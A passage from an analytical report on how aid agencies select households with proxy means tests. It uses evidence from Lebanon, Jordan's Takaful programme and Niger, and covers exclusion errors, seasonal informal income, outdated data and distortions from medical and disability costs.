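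Defenders of proxy means tests reply that every method makes mistakes, and that the tests should not have to be perfect when the errors of the alternatives go unmeasured. O'Callaghan, Trembley and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the UNHCR/WFP Joint Action for Multipurpose Cash Assistance in Lebanon*, heard this view from many interviewees, especially agency staff. Before the agencies scored refugees from their files, they sent teams door to door, which was expensive and missed up to 30 percent of the population. The interviewees also said that the formula's exclusion error was typical of proxy means tests worldwide, though if the typical error is more than a quarter, it is still high.

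The defenders are right that a fair comparison needs the same population, the same number of places and the same definition of need. Existing comparisons favour proxy means tests, but only slightly. Baliki and colleagues conclude from a review of earlier studies that the tests are a little more precise than selection by category or by community, with no significant difference in what the programmes achieve. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray describe a comparison by Schnitzer and Stoeffler (2024) of nine programmes in six Sahel countries, in which proxy means tests identified poor households better than communities did. Neither method worked well where most people were similarly poor.

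Studies like these may also favour the tests if they judge success by household spending, which most of the tests predict. A food programme has a different aim. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray cite an evaluation of food vouchers in Burkina Faso by Fortin and colleagues (2016). Selecting by area identified the vulnerable districts, but the proxy means test did not reliably identify the most vulnerable households within them.

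### When nearly everyone is poor

Syrian refugees in Lebanon are an extreme example of a population whose households differ little from one another. WFP and UNHCR jointly run their cash assistance, which includes money for food. It uses a lower line than the one for Lebanese families, the survival minimum expenditure basket, which is the cost of the bare essentials. The price of the food in that basket, in Lebanese pounds, rose about elevenfold between October 2019 and December 2021. O'Callaghan and colleagues report that almost 90 percent of the refugees were living in extreme poverty by 2020, and that a similar share could not afford the basket in 2021.

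The agencies class a household as "severely vulnerable" if its predicted spending is below the survival basket. De Soye and Saghir note that about 90 percent of refugee households fell into this class, and that the formula distinguishes poorly between them. The threshold therefore does little to narrow the choice of households, which depends instead on their ranking within the class. O'Callaghan and colleagues list the difficulty of basing meaningful decisions on that ranking among the method's main disadvantages.

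This happens because a formula can predict only the differences in welfare that go with differences in traits. If a collapsing economy pushes most families down to a similar level, those differences shrink, but the unexplained ones, such as those due to a week's work or a loan from a cousin, may not. Suppose the explained variation falls to a quarter of its earlier size and the unexplained variation stays the same. An R² of 0.56 then becomes 0.14/(0.14 + 0.44), or 0.24. In the example of 1,000 households, the formula would miss 168 of the 500 neediest instead of 115.

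Even a perfect ranking would do little to lower the exclusion error, the usual measure, when most households are needy. If 900 of 1,000 households are below the line and the agency can serve 500, perfect scores leave out 400 of the 900 needy households (44 percent), and a lottery leaves out about 450 (50 percent). A good ranking could still matter a great deal to the most desperate of the 900, but the exclusion error does not reflect this because it gives every household below the line equal weight.

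The choice of indicator can matter more than the accuracy of the formula. In *Geographic poverty targeting in social protection programs*, Altındağ, O'Connell and Achour (2024) studied an experiment in the same refugee programme, which divided its budget between 26 districts in four different ways. Zahle, a farming district in the Bekaa Valley, was home to 15.6 percent of all refugees below the spending line, but only 4.9 percent of those who were food insecure by a measure of coping behaviour. Many refugees there live in informal settlements, where they pay little or no rent and food grows nearby. Even with accurate data, Zahle would get three times as much of the budget under the spending rule as under the food insecurity rule.

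### When the budget decides

An agency can also correctly find that a household is in need and still lack the money to help it. WFP reported in September 2025 that, according to new survey data, 838,000 Syrian refugees in Lebanon were eligible for assistance from November 2025 to April 2026. WFP and UNHCR had money for 422,000 of them, so about half, or 416,000 people, would have gone without help however they were ranked.

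The scores decide which half of the 838,000 people get places. If the two agencies ranked everyone with a formula whose R² within that group was 0.56, an estimated 97,000 of the neediest half would lose their places to less needy people. If R² was 0.24, the figure would be about 141,000. Both figures are illustrative because nobody has published the formula's accuracy within the eligible group. They also understate the problem if the agencies wrongly left some people out of the 838,000.

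Review can help households that the formula ranked wrongly, but reaching those it correctly ranked below the last funded place takes more money. In its 2021 guidance, WFP warns that measured exclusion errors rise "by definition" when an agency prioritizes some households over others. A single published exclusion figure therefore combines households missed because of formula errors with those left out for lack of funds, and readers can't tell from it whether better data, better staff or more money would help.

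### Errors of design and implementation

WFP's guidance also separates mistakes in the rules from mistakes in applying them. A design error occurs when the criteria leave out people in need or include people who are not in need. For example, a rule that favours large families with children can miss an elderly couple with nothing to eat. An implementation error occurs when somebody meets the criteria and gets nothing, or gets aid without meeting them. The guidance gives the example of mothers who qualify for a nutrition programme but do not come because nobody told them where and when to collect the food.

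The refugee programme in Lebanon misjudged households both because of how its formula was designed and because its files were outdated. O'Callaghan and colleagues found that earlier versions of the formula underrepresented small households and the urban poor, and took no account of higher living costs in and around Beirut. The formula also made families who borrowed to buy essentials look better off, because it counted the borrowed money as spending. Entering a family's details correctly would not have fixed these design errors. One person told the evaluators that only 58 percent of registration data in 2022 was less than two years old. Consultants who modelled the effect of old data saw no substantial risk to the selection, but many of the people interviewed were worried about it.

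Selection errors and delivery errors add up. Suppose a formula selects 385 of 500 needy households and misses 115, and then 10 percent of the 385 receive nothing because of wrong addresses, missed messages or mistakes by a partner organisation. About 39 more needy households go without, which brings the total to 154, or 31 percent, while a test of the formula alone would find 23 percent.

### The missing error data

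WFP told its offices in 2021 to measure both kinds of error at least once a year where conditions change quickly. To do this, an office needs to sample households, including some that get no aid, and record whether each one receives assistance, whether it meets the criteria, and how well it is eating or living. The office can then count the needy households it has missed and see whether the mistakes came from the rules or from how they were applied.

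In practice WFP does not do this systematically, and its strategic evaluation noted that earlier audits and reviews had identified the problem. Most routine monitoring covers only households that received food or cash, so it can identify recipients who did not need help but not needy households that were refused. In Nigeria, WFP asked people whether they knew the selection criteria or which organisation had chosen the recipients. The answers help in judging communication, but an office cannot calculate an error rate from them.

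Of the seven countries in the evaluation, only Jordan, which used a joint proxy means test, had WFP monitoring that compared people with and without aid. The evaluators also praised how WFP's assessment and programme staff in Jordan share responsibility for selection and use monitoring results. But they reported no error rates from Jordan, and a comparison like this does not directly produce them. If recipients and non-recipients eat equally well, the formula may have failed to find the hungrier families, or it may have found them and the aid may have closed the gap. To separate these explanations, WFP would need to know how the recipients would have eaten without aid.

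An earlier study in Jordan came closer to this by following the same families through a cut. In 2015, a funding crisis reduced or stopped assistance for 299,000 people from vulnerable households. According to WFP's guidance, the share of households with poor or borderline food consumption then rose by 43 percentage points. The share sending children to work rose from 5 to 29 percent, and the share with a member who begged rose from 4 to 13 percent. Families took several months to recover after the aid resumed. The sample did not represent everyone on assistance, and there was no comparison group, so other changes in those months may have contributed. But the cut probably contributed too, given how large the changes were.

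### What households lose

The experiment with food parcels for Lebanese families gives a more reliable estimate of how a refusal affects a household. WFP assigned the four selection methods at random, so chance determined whether a household that qualified under only some of them kept its parcels. Baliki and colleagues compared such households that lost their parcels with similar ones that kept them, about 6 and 12 months after the cut. The table shows the differences.

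| Outcome | After about 6 months | After about 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| FCS (0 to 112) | 1.5 points lower | No significant difference |
| Days a week with pulses, such as lentils | 0.33 fewer | 0.20 fewer |
| Monthly household spending on food | $13.42 more | $11.00 more |
| Coping index (0 to 56, higher is worse) | 0.70 points higher | 1.26 points higher |
| Life satisfaction | 0.11 standard deviations lower | 0.18 lower |
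| Trust in UN agencies and NGOs | 0.25 standard deviations lower | 0.13 lower |

The average losses in diet were small. Families kept up their intake of staple foods by spending more, mostly on credit, but ate fewer lentils and beans. Baliki and colleagues calculate that the extra spending was roughly 40 percent of the value of one parcel. A family of four had been getting two parcels, so the average increase in spending would have replaced only about a fifth of what it lost. After six months, families without parcels were 4 percentage points more likely to have sold household goods, and after a year they were 2 points more likely to have sold productive assets, which could make it harder to earn a living later.

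The 12-month results probably understate the harm, because 74 percent of the dropped households had by then received three months of emergency cash. For a family of six, the cash was worth up to $145, compared with about $95 for the food parcels. The gap in Food Consumption Score (FCS) closed, as one would expect, but the gaps in coping behaviour and life satisfaction widened. This may be partly because three months of cash would not necessarily let households repay their debts or replace possessions they had sold.

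Earlier warning of the cut did not help. WFP gave 960 randomly chosen households six months' notice and kept sending them parcels during that time. Once the parcels stopped, these households fared about as badly as those that had learned of the cut just before it happened. Baliki and colleagues suggest that the families had little ability to save money or store food.

The losses in Lebanon appear milder than those in Jordan. Part of the difference may come from the lack of a comparison group in Jordan, but the people also differed, as Lebanese families had other resources. A parcel was also worth only a small share of a typical Lebanese family's spending. Results from other countries vary too. Baliki and colleagues cite evaluations that found worse food or nutrition among people who lost aid in Kenya, Rwanda, Benin and the Central African Republic, while in Nigeria a 70 percent cut in rations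 reportedly had no effect on similar measures.

The Lebanese averages also leave out the families that a wrong refusal might hurt most. Families that all four methods would have kept never lost their parcels through the selection, so there is no estimate of how a refusal would have affected them. The closest evidence comes from families that three of the four methods would have kept. In the first six months after losing their parcels, these families did not significantly increase their food spending, whereas families that only one method would have kept did. The diets and coping behaviour of the families kept by three methods also tended to worsen more, although that pattern was weaker.

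This suggests that the neediest families had the most to gain from the parcels, but that is not true of every programme. Baliki and colleagues describe a study of cash transfers, not food aid, by Haushofer and colleagues (2025), which compared choosing the most deprived households with choosing those that a machine-learning model expected to benefit most. The second approach had a larger total effect but could exclude some of the most vulnerable people. A household with some land or a small shop may turn a grant into lasting income, while a poorer one without either may spend it on food and soon be as poor as before. That is a weak reason to refuse the poorer household if the programme is meant to prevent hunger.

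Predicting who will benefit is also difficult. In their experiment with Syrian refugees, Altındağ and colleagues found that the effects of the cash varied considerably between districts, but that the data that agencies usually have were little help in predicting where the effects would be largest. They concluded that directing money to the places with the most to gain would take extensive local knowledge of markets and families' constraints.

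## Informal income and circumstances that change

Agencies use formulas partly because they cannot reliably record what poor families earn. Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues (2021) point out in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* that most people in developing countries work informally, which makes trustworthy income figures scarce and costly. The difficulty remains with a formula, because analysts fit it to survey data in which the same kinds of people reported the same kinds of income.

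### Earnings without paperwork

People who unload lorries or sell vegetables from a cart usually have no payslip or other proof of their earnings, which change every week. When an interviewer asks about the past month, they have to add up twenty or so days of different earnings from memory, and vegetable sellers also have to subtract what they paid for stock. A brother abroad may send money in some months and not in others. A family that buys food on credit spends more now and will have to spend less later. A meal at a relative's house raises a family's Food Consumption Score (FCS) but does not appear in any account of its income.

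People also have reasons not to report informal income. An applicant who mentions a second job may lose food aid, and in the Rohingya camps, reporting wages also means admitting to working illegally.

A formula that estimates need from housing and assets can wrongly include some households and exclude others. A household with poor housing and no car may stay on the list because the money a son sends every month isn't recorded. If a household owns a van and a small shop, the formula assumes income from them and can remove the household from the list even if the shop earns nothing. When the agency has a fixed number of places, the first household may be receiving aid in place of the second.

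Timing alone can produce the same result. Suppose a day labourer with a family of five earns $12 a day, and the agency helps families with less than $35 per person a month. He works 22 days a month in the three months when builders and farmers are hiring, 10 days a month in six ordinary months, and 4 days a month in three slack months.

| Month of interview | Earnings | Per person | Below $35? |
|---|---|---|---|
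| Good | $264 | $52.80 | No |
| Ordinary | $120 | $24.00 | Yes |
| Slack | $48 | $9.60 | Yes |
| Average over the year | $138 | $27.60 | Yes |

If the agency scores families on reported income, a family that relies on a casual labourer loses its place if it is interviewed in a good month. Under a pure proxy means test, the labourer's earnings never enter his own family's score, but they can still affect the formula if he is among the few thousand people in the training survey. One good month does little harm there, since somebody else's bad month offsets it. But if the whole survey falls in a single season, the formula treats every household with a casual labourer as richer, or poorer, than it is over the year. The Lebanese training survey, for example, ran only from January to May. Changes in household finances can be large. In quarterly data described by the World Economic Forum (2016),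 40 percent of households were poor in some quarters and not in others.

Measured consumption also depends on how a survey collects the data. In *Methods of Household Consumption Measurement through Surveys*, Beegle, De Weerdt and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned about 4,000 Tanzanian households to eight ways of measuring consumption. Some kept diaries, while others answered recall questions that differed in the list of items and the period covered. Households reported lower consumption in recall questions than in diaries that each adult kept personally, and the gap was larger in poorer households and in those with more adults. One likely reason is that the person who answers does not know everything the others bought or ate. A formula fitted to recall data would reproduce this error, underestimating what households with several adults consume and ranking them ahead of smaller households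 that are just as poor.

### Jordan's Takaful programme

The most detailed account of how these problems affect applicants concerns a national cash programme in Jordan, not food aid. The National Aid Fund, a government agency, launched Takaful in 2019 with World Bank support to make monthly payments to poor Jordanian families. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on 70 interviews from October 2021 to April 2023, 36 of them with individuals or families who had applied to Takaful. The researchers also spoke to officials, charities and shop staff who fill in applications for a fee, and analysed 395 posts and comments from two Facebook groups. Their sample was not random, so the findings show how the method can go wrong but not how often it does.

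Takaful used 57 indicators to estimate each family's income and wealth, and took most of the data from a registry linked to 37 government agencies. More than 400,000 households applied in the first half of 2022 for 120,000 places, so the program would have had to turn away about seven in ten even with a perfect ranking.

The agency also asked applicants for their income, and used that figure if it was higher than the formula's estimate. Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, set out the rule as it works in Takaful's successor, the Unified Cash Transfer:

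Score = the higher of estimated and reported income ÷ household size

A family qualifies if its score is below 119.2 dinars (about $168) per person a month. The score uses the higher of the family's reported income and the formula's estimate, which guards against under-reporting but also means that one overestimate is enough for a refusal. A family of five with a true income of 500 dinars has 100 per person and should qualify. If the formula estimates its income at 650, the score is 130 and the family is refused, whatever it reports. The family is also refused if the formula is right but the father reports the 650 dinars he made in a good month. Suppose each figure has a one in five chance of being wrongly above the cutoff, and the two errors are independent. Using either figure alone would wrongly refuse 20 percent of such families, while using the higher of the two would wrongly refuse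 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 percent.

The form made matters worse by limiting how far expenses could exceed income. Several applicants told Human Rights Watch that it rejected any expenses higher than their income, while the agency said expenses could exceed income by about 20 percent. Abdelhameed, who worked in an Amman coffee shop, earned 250 dinars a month and needed 460 for rent, bills and other costs. Even with the 20 percent allowance, he would have had to leave out 160 dinars of expenses or claim an income of at least 383. Ten applicants said they had changed their figures so the form would accept them. One of them, a pharmacist's assistant who had lost his job, entered an income of 300 dinars that he did not have. An invented income counts against a family whenever it is higher than the formula's estimate.

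The agency said it introduced the limit after finding that many applicants declared no income and high expenses. That gave it reason to suspect undeclared income, but the money may also come from loans or relatives, and some families stop paying the rent. The National Aid Fund's own baseline report on Takaful discusses spending in excess of income under the heading of economic vulnerabilities.

### Cars, shops and electricity bills

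Takaful automatically excluded families with a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars. An older car only lowered a family's chances, and the agency said that about a quarter of the families it paid owned one. In Burbaita, a poor village in the south, residents used old cars to fetch water, though one resident, Mariam, said her family sometimes could not afford the diesel. A community activist there had six or seven neighbours' cars registered in his own name to help them qualify, so the registry did not list them as owners. Elsewhere, an applicant who had sold his car was still listed as its owner.

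Owning a business or livestock raises similar problems. An Amman tailor who lost his support in 2020 had borrowed 12,000 dinars to cover his electricity, rent and other basic needs. For livestock, the formula assumed an income per animal based on Ministry of Agriculture data, so a goat that gives no milk may count the same as one that does.

The agency also treated high electricity use as a sign of higher income. Nearly everyone Human Rights Watch asked about it used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with a median of 300. Some of this use probably reflects poverty. According to a 2020 study the organisation cites, almost three-quarters of the low-to-middle-income households surveyed in Amman lived in poorly insulated flats, and poor families often cannot afford to replace old, wasteful appliances. Other families share a meter with their neighbours.

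These proxies may be right on average, since cars and large bills probably go with higher spending across a whole country. But a villager who uses a car to fetch water gets the same deduction as an office worker with a similar car. Someone who visits the family can find out what the car is for, and a reviewer could add that kind of fact. The interviews cannot establish how much a car mattered in any one refusal, because most applicants were guessing at the reason and the agency would not disclose the weights.

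Some errors came from the rules for counting household members, so no visit could correct them. Takaful counted only Jordanian citizens, and Jordanian women generally cannot pass their citizenship to their children. The programme treated "Fatima" as living alone, although she had an Egyptian husband, four children and a family income of 300 dinars. Her score of 300 would be far above the successor programme's cutoff of 119.2 dinars, while a family of six Jordanians with the same income would have 50 dinars each and could qualify easily.

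### The replies, and what has changed

The National Aid Fund replied that its indicators measure several dimensions of poverty and that, apart from newer cars and larger businesses, none excludes a family by itself. It also said it visits homes to check the data. The World Bank called Takaful "amongst the most redistributive and cost-effective" programmes against poverty in Jordan, and estimated in a later fact sheet that the cash reduced poverty by 1.4 percentage points in 2021. This is good evidence that much of the money reached poor people, but it doesn't show how many other poor people the formula wrongly excluded. The fact sheet also states that applicants can see their score and the reasons for exclusion, but Fatima told Human Rights Watch that she appealed and got no explanation.

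The agency has become more open. In 2023 it declined to release its full list of indicators, saying that the indicators and their weights were "constantly changing". Janz and Nimeh, who worked with the agency's cooperation, include the full model for the Unified Cash Transfer in an appendix, along with eleven filters that exclude families automatically. The programme has also grown. According to Zawya's *Jordan*, it supported 198,868 households in 2025, partly because the agency moved in families from an older scheme, and field staff surveyed 36,866 households that year.

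The method has changed less. The programme still uses the higher of estimated and reported income, and its formula comes from a 2017–2018 survey. The official poverty rate was 15.7 percent at the time of the survey and had risen to 24.1 percent by early 2022. A new social registry, due at the end of 2025, was delayed until June 2026, according to Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program*. Mistakes in the existing registry could also start to affect families' access to more than cash aid, because in 2024 the government approved its use for five more services, including health insurance and energy support, according to the World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024).

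### After the census

A household's circumstances can change soon after its interview. WFP's 2023 census in Lebanon was a year old when the war with Israel escalated. In an audit of its Lebanese operations, WFP (2025) cites an estimate that 1.3 million people were displaced. The scores based on the census did not reflect who had since lost a home or a job. WFP responded with emergency food aid for 431,000 Lebanese.

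Smaller events can change a family's needs just as suddenly, and a formula may not reflect the change correctly even when the agency learns of the event. A family of five in Jordan with an estimated income of 550 dinars, or 110 per person, would qualify for cash. If the father dies, the estimated income is divided among four people. Unless the estimate falls by at least 13 percent, the score rises above the cutoff of 119.2, and the widow loses the cash as well as her husband's wages. The formula favours households headed by women, but much of the estimate depends on things like housing and schooling, which his death does not change.

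Once the registry includes a new baby, the birth has the opposite effect on the score, because the same income is divided among more people. Recoveries can also go unnoticed. Janz and Nimeh report that until summer 2024 the Unified Cash Transfer removed no households, even if their situation had improved substantially. When places are limited, a family that has recovered can keep out one that has just become poor.

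More powerful statistical methods do not solve this problem. On its Data Blog, the World Bank describes the same failure in models that estimate national poverty rates. When a shock hits, welfare can drop sharply while housing, possessions and education barely change. Replacing a simple regression with a random forest adds no information about the drop. More current data, perhaps from phone records, might help.

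How much a shock harms the selection depends on which families it affects. If prices rise and everyone's real spending falls by 30 percent, the ranking stays the same. A programme that serves the bottom 43 percent still picks the same families, but one that compares predictions with a fixed line will now find far too few in need. If one family in five loses its income, the ranking is wrong, and the formula does not show which families' positions have changed.

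The weights also age, because the link between traits and spending changes. A mobile phone may mark a family as well off in one decade and mean little in the next. In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) studied both kinds of ageing with national surveys from six low- and middle-income countries, and found that the accuracy of proxy means tests falls by roughly 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points a year. At that rate, a programme that waits five years to update its data and formula loses 7 to 10 points.

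Evidence from Niger suggests that formulas go out of date at a similar pace there. In *How to Target Households in Adaptive Social Protection Systems?*, Schnitzer (2019) re-estimated the weights of a formula based on a 2007 survey, using data from 2011. The share of wrongly selected households fell by 7 percentage points, though some of the gain may come from testing the new weights on the survey that produced them. Earlier studies that Schnitzer cites disagree about whether delays in updating a formula matter much.

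Some programmes use data far older than five years. L'Orient Today's *In Middle East, poor miss out as 'faulty' algorithms target aid* reports that researchers found anti-poverty programmes in Lebanon and Yemen, also not food aid, using census data more than ten years old. Chad Anderson, a social protection consultant, compared such systems to "a random lottery". The comparison may be fair for temporary hunger, but it is too harsh for lasting poverty, which even a weak formula identifies better than a lottery would.

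### Selecting on current hunger

WFP's *Concerns Regarding the Use of Outcome Indicators During the Targeting Process*, a June 2025 advisory, tells country offices not to select households by their Food Consumption Score (FCS), which measures how a family is eating now. Several offices have selected the families with the lowest scores, and some donors have suggested doing so. This approach might catch sudden need that stable traits miss. Under the advisory, offices may use the FCS to choose areas or monitor results, but they should select households by traits that make hunger likely, such as having no working adult.

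WFP's main objection to selecting households by their Food Consumption Score (FCS) is that the score changes too quickly. It rises after a harvest and falls in the lean season, so a list based on it could be wrong within weeks. Staff also cannot verify later what a family ate. If people learn that a low score brings food, they may under-report their meals or even eat less. An office that selects households by FCS also can no longer use the score as an independent check on whether it selected well.

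Aid itself also raises the score. In Lebanon, a family scoring 41, just below the acceptable level, might get parcels, rise to 42.5, lose the parcels at the next review and fall back to 41. The parcels raised scores so little that only families very close to that level would go back and forth like this, but with a full ration many more could.

These are good reasons not to rank families by last week's meals, but they don't solve the problem of sudden need. WFP acknowledges in the advisory that food insecurity is "transient and rapidly evolving", and its sample criteria include a natural disaster, conflict or other violence in the past three to six months. Such a criterion works only if staff keep asking families about recent events, because a 2023 census can't show that a family fled its home in 2024.

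Schnitzer's study followed 867 households through a lean season and the harvest after it, in the part of Niger that combines farming and herding. Interviewers visited them in the summer and again in the autumn of 2011. About 37 percent were poor in both rounds and 21 percent in only one. By contrast, 8 percent were food insecure in both rounds and 25 percent in only one, so about three-quarters of the households that went short of food did so temporarily.

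Schnitzer then simulated several ways of choosing 30 percent of households. One was the proxy means test from a government cash programme, which used traits such as family size, land, animals and possessions. Another was a formula that aid groups used to give out cash in the lean season, under an approach they called household economy analysis. The formula also included monthly income and how many months a family's own harvest would last. The table shows the inclusion error in percent when the neediest 30 percent count as in need, calculated from the differences Schnitzer reports. The exclusion error is the same.

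| Method | Error in finding low consumption, averaged over both seasons | Error in finding low FCS in the lean season |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 70 | 70 |
| Proxy means test | 43 | 70 |
| Household economy formula | 72 | 52 |
| Whole areas, chosen for poverty (first column) or hunger (second) | 54 | 40 |
| Areas first, then the better formula for each aim | 40 | 43 |

The proxy means test was much better at finding lasting poverty, but no better than a lottery at finding lean-season hunger. The families it picked had on average 4.3 more members than those picked by the household economy formula, and at least twice as many animals, which they could sell in a bad year. They also had more income, and their harvests lasted longer.

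This supports the objection that stable traits miss sudden need. It does not show that agencies should select on the FCS, because the formula that better identified hunger did not use it. It used changing causes of hunger, such as a failed harvest, which is compatible with WFP's advice. Choosing whole areas worked at least as well, since a drought tends to hit everyone in a village at once. In such a crisis, an agency may not need household scores if it knows which villages are hungry.

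In practice, both approaches would probably do worse than in the simulation. Schnitzer assumed that the agency knows the average FCS in each small area, which it seldom does. The survey also measured income and harvests with detailed questions, whereas aid workers ask one question about each. Monthly income is the most obvious thing to ask about when need changes quickly, but it is among the hardest things to record for a day labourer.

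## Medical costs and disability

Illness can make a family look better off than it is, because the money it pays for treatment counts as spending. If two families of four in Lebanon each spend $320 a month, they rank equally on total spending, at $80 per person, which is above the minimum expenditure basket of $71. But if one of them pays $100 of this for treatment, it has $55 per person left for everything else.

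The basket may include some health care, but probably not enough to close that gap. According to *Leaving No One Behind* by Ramadi, Galliver and Carter (2022), health made up about 8 percent of the survival basket for Syrian refugees in Lebanon in November 2021. At that rate, everything else in the $71 basket would cost about $65, still $10 more than the family has.

A family that borrows for treatment can even look richer than its healthy neighbours. If it borrows the $100 and keeps spending $320 on everything else, its recorded spending is $420, or $105 per person. The poorest families are less likely to be able to do this. The World Bank notes in its guidance for analysts, *On the Construction of a Consumption Aggregate for Inequality and Poverty Analysis* (2022), that large one-off costs displace other spending most in poorer families and in those that had no chance to prepare.

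### How the error enters a formula

A proxy means test can extend the mistake to families that pay no medical bills at all. Suppose that healthy families in the training survey spend $80 per person and nothing on medicine. In otherwise similar families with a chronically ill member, lost work has reduced spending on everything else to $72, and medicine adds $12, for a total of $84. The weight on chronic illness then depends on whether the outcome includes the medicine:

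With medicine: log(84/80) = +0.05

Without medicine: log(72/80) = −0.11

In the first case, illness raises a family's predicted spending by 5 percent. In the second, it lowers the prediction by 10 percent.

The formula gives the same weight to every household with a chronically ill member, including those that cannot afford treatment. For a family that spends $72 per person and buys no medicine, it would predict $84, about 17 percent too high. If the census does not record illness, medical spending can still raise the weights of traits associated with that spending, such as having an elderly member.

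Health spending rises with disability. Banks, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the magnitude and scope of disability-related direct costs*, reviewed 75 studies, 29 of which compared health costs between people with and without disabilities or before and after a disability began. Of those 29, 28 found significantly higher costs with disability. A study in Indonesia found that health spending rose 31 percent when adults developed a limitation in their daily activities.

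The spending measure behind the Lebanese food parcel lists probably includes medical costs. It covers food and non-food spending, although Baliki and colleagues do not mention health among their examples, which include electricity, transport and education. Their follow-up surveys, which used WFP's standard approach, asked about medical care among the less frequent costs, which people reported over six months. If the training survey did the same, a $600 operation would add $100 a month to a family's recorded spending if they were interviewed within six months of it, and nothing if they were interviewed later.

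It is harder to tell whether the formula treated illness as a sign of wealth, because Baliki and colleagues published the scorecard's weights but not those of the proxy means tests. Households on the scorecard's list were 21.7 percentage points more likely to have a disabled member than those on the spending test's list. This gap is weak evidence of a fault in the spending test, because the experts gave disability a lot of points on the scorecard.

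The list based on the Food Consumption Score (FCS) is a better comparison, since medical bills cannot raise that score. If medical bills had kept households with a disabled member off the spending list, the FCS list should contain more of these households. It contains about the same share (0.7 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could produce). This suggests that medical bills did little to keep disabled people off the spending list, but the result is not firm, because the FCS model was weak and the households on the two lists also differ in size and age. The published comparison of the lists does not cover chronic illness.

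Households with a disabled member had greater needs. In the group that WFP assigned to the spending test, they scored 2.6 points lower on the Food Consumption Score in mid-2024 than other households and spent about $29 less a month on food. By early 2025, both gaps had shrunk to a size that chance could explain.

### Taking medical costs out

One correction is to leave health spending out of the measure of consumption. Deaton and Zaidi (2002) recommend this in most cases in their guidelines on measuring consumption, and World Bank lecture slides repeat the advice, though they call the decision "controversial". When someone falls ill and pays for treatment, the family's total spending rises, which makes the family look better off when it is worse off. An ideal measure would subtract the harm done by the illness and add the benefit of the treatment, but nobody can measure the harm.

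Deaton and Zaidi would leave out health spending unless it rises strongly with a household's total spending, in which case it gives useful information about living standards. In five of the six countries for which they give estimates, it rose less than proportionally. They acknowledge that a measure without health spending misses the difference between two equally ill people when only one pays for treatment.

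The World Bank's 2022 guidance is more cautious about large, irregular costs in general. It notes that a family facing such a cost has usually cut back elsewhere, so neither its total spending nor what remains after subtracting the cost shows how it normally lives. The case for leaving out a cost is stronger if the family could plan for it, as with most weddings but not emergency surgery. A food agency, however, needs to know what a family has left for food, so the remainder is more useful to it, even if temporarily low.

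The next table compares the two families from the beginning with two others. Each of the three families with someone ill needs treatment that costs $100 a month. The last column deducts that $100 whether or not the family bought the treatment.

| Family of four | Total spending per person | After deducting medical payments | After deducting needed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | $80 | $80 | $80 |
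| Ill, cuts other spending to pay | $80 | $55 | $55 |
| Ill, borrows to pay | $105 | $80 | $80 |
| Ill, goes without treatment | $75 | $75 | $50 |

None of the four families is below the $71 line on total spending. Deducting medical payments puts the family that cut back below the line, but not the family that went without treatment, which has the least money of the four and is still ill. That family falls below the line only if the agency deducts the cost of the treatment it needs. The family that borrowed looks secure in every column until it has to repay the loan. A line of about $65, which excludes health care from the basket as well, gives the same results.

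If the survey recorded health costs separately, correcting the training data would take little work, because analysts would only have to subtract those costs for a few thousand households. Spending on medicine would then no longer make a family look better off, but the formula could still make only an average adjustment for illness, whether a family spends $5 a month on pills or $100 on treatment. To tell such families apart, the agency would have to ask every applicant about medical costs. Applicants could exaggerate these costs, and their answers would still leave out treatment they needed but went without.

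### Treatment that families cannot afford

There is good evidence that refugees in Lebanon go without care for lack of money. For *Multi-Purpose Cash Assistance in Lebanon* (2020), Chaaban, Ghattas and colleagues visited 11,457 Syrian refugee households in 2018 and 2019. They compared families on either side of the cutoff for a monthly top-up of about $175 from WFP or the UN refugee agency, added to $27 per person. Families that had received the top-up for more than a year were 8.3 percentage points more likely to use primary health care than those without it.

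Families close to the cutoff were otherwise much alike, so the difference suggests that some families without the top-up needed a doctor and could not pay for one. The share of families that reported needing hospital treatment was also 9.9 percentage points lower with the long-term top-up. Earlier care may have prevented some emergencies, but families with the top-up also ate better and did less dangerous work, which could have had the same effect.

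In late 2021, Ramadi and colleagues surveyed the spending of 1,321 refugee households that received WFP's cash for food and other needs, in four groups of 236 to 399. Households with a member over 60 spent 11 percent of their money on health and 46 percent on food. The other groups spent 6 to 8 percent on health and 58 or 59 percent on food. Ramadi and colleagues conclude that families with older members pay for medicine at the expense of food, though these families are also smaller, which may explain part of the difference. Economists usually take a low food share as a sign that a household is comfortable, but that would be a mistake here.

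Households with a disabled member reported a greater need for specialised care, but they spent about the same share of their money on health as typical households. Some were rationing medicine. One parent could not afford the full supply of a son's pills, which cost 800,000 Lebanese pounds, and gave them every second day instead of daily. A spending survey would record about half the cost of the treatment he needed, so deducting medical payments would correct for only that half.

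Among households with an older member that needed services for chronic illness, 44 percent had no access to them, and the share was higher in the other groups. Depending on the group, 76 to 89 percent of households bought food on credit, and older people described borrowing to buy medicine. In the three groups with particular vulnerabilities, the median household had repaid no debt in the previous month. The survey took place during steep inflation, after Lebanon had removed most subsidies, so the percentages may have changed since.

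### The extra costs of disability

Disability often reduces what a family earns, because the disabled person or a relative caring for them has to give up work. The family may also have to pay for things that others do not need, such as a wheelchair, a carer's time or taxi rides to a clinic. Researchers call the lost earnings an indirect cost and the purchases direct costs. Banks and colleagues point out that measures of poverty often reflect lost earnings through household income. Most ignore the direct costs, because they are based on the assumption that people with and without disabilities need the same amount of money.

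The Lebanese spending test makes this assumption in its equivalence scale, which adjusts spending for the number and age of household members. If a couple with two small children spends $210 a month, the test counts this as $100 per person, whether or not one of the children uses a wheelchair.

One way to estimate what the scale leaves out is the standard-of-living method, which compares households that have the same income but differ in whether they have a disabled member. A study of China, *Urban–rural difference in the costs of disability and its effects on poverty* (2022), sets out the equation:

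S = αY + βD + γX + k

S is the household's standard of living, measured, for example, by its possessions, and Y is its income. D is 1 if the household has a disabled member and 0 if not. X stands for other traits, such as size and location, and k is a constant. If disability lowers living standards, β is negative, and the household needs an extra income of −β/α to offset the effect. Suppose another $10 a month raises S by 1 point and disability lowers it by 5 points. The extra cost of disability is then $50 a month.

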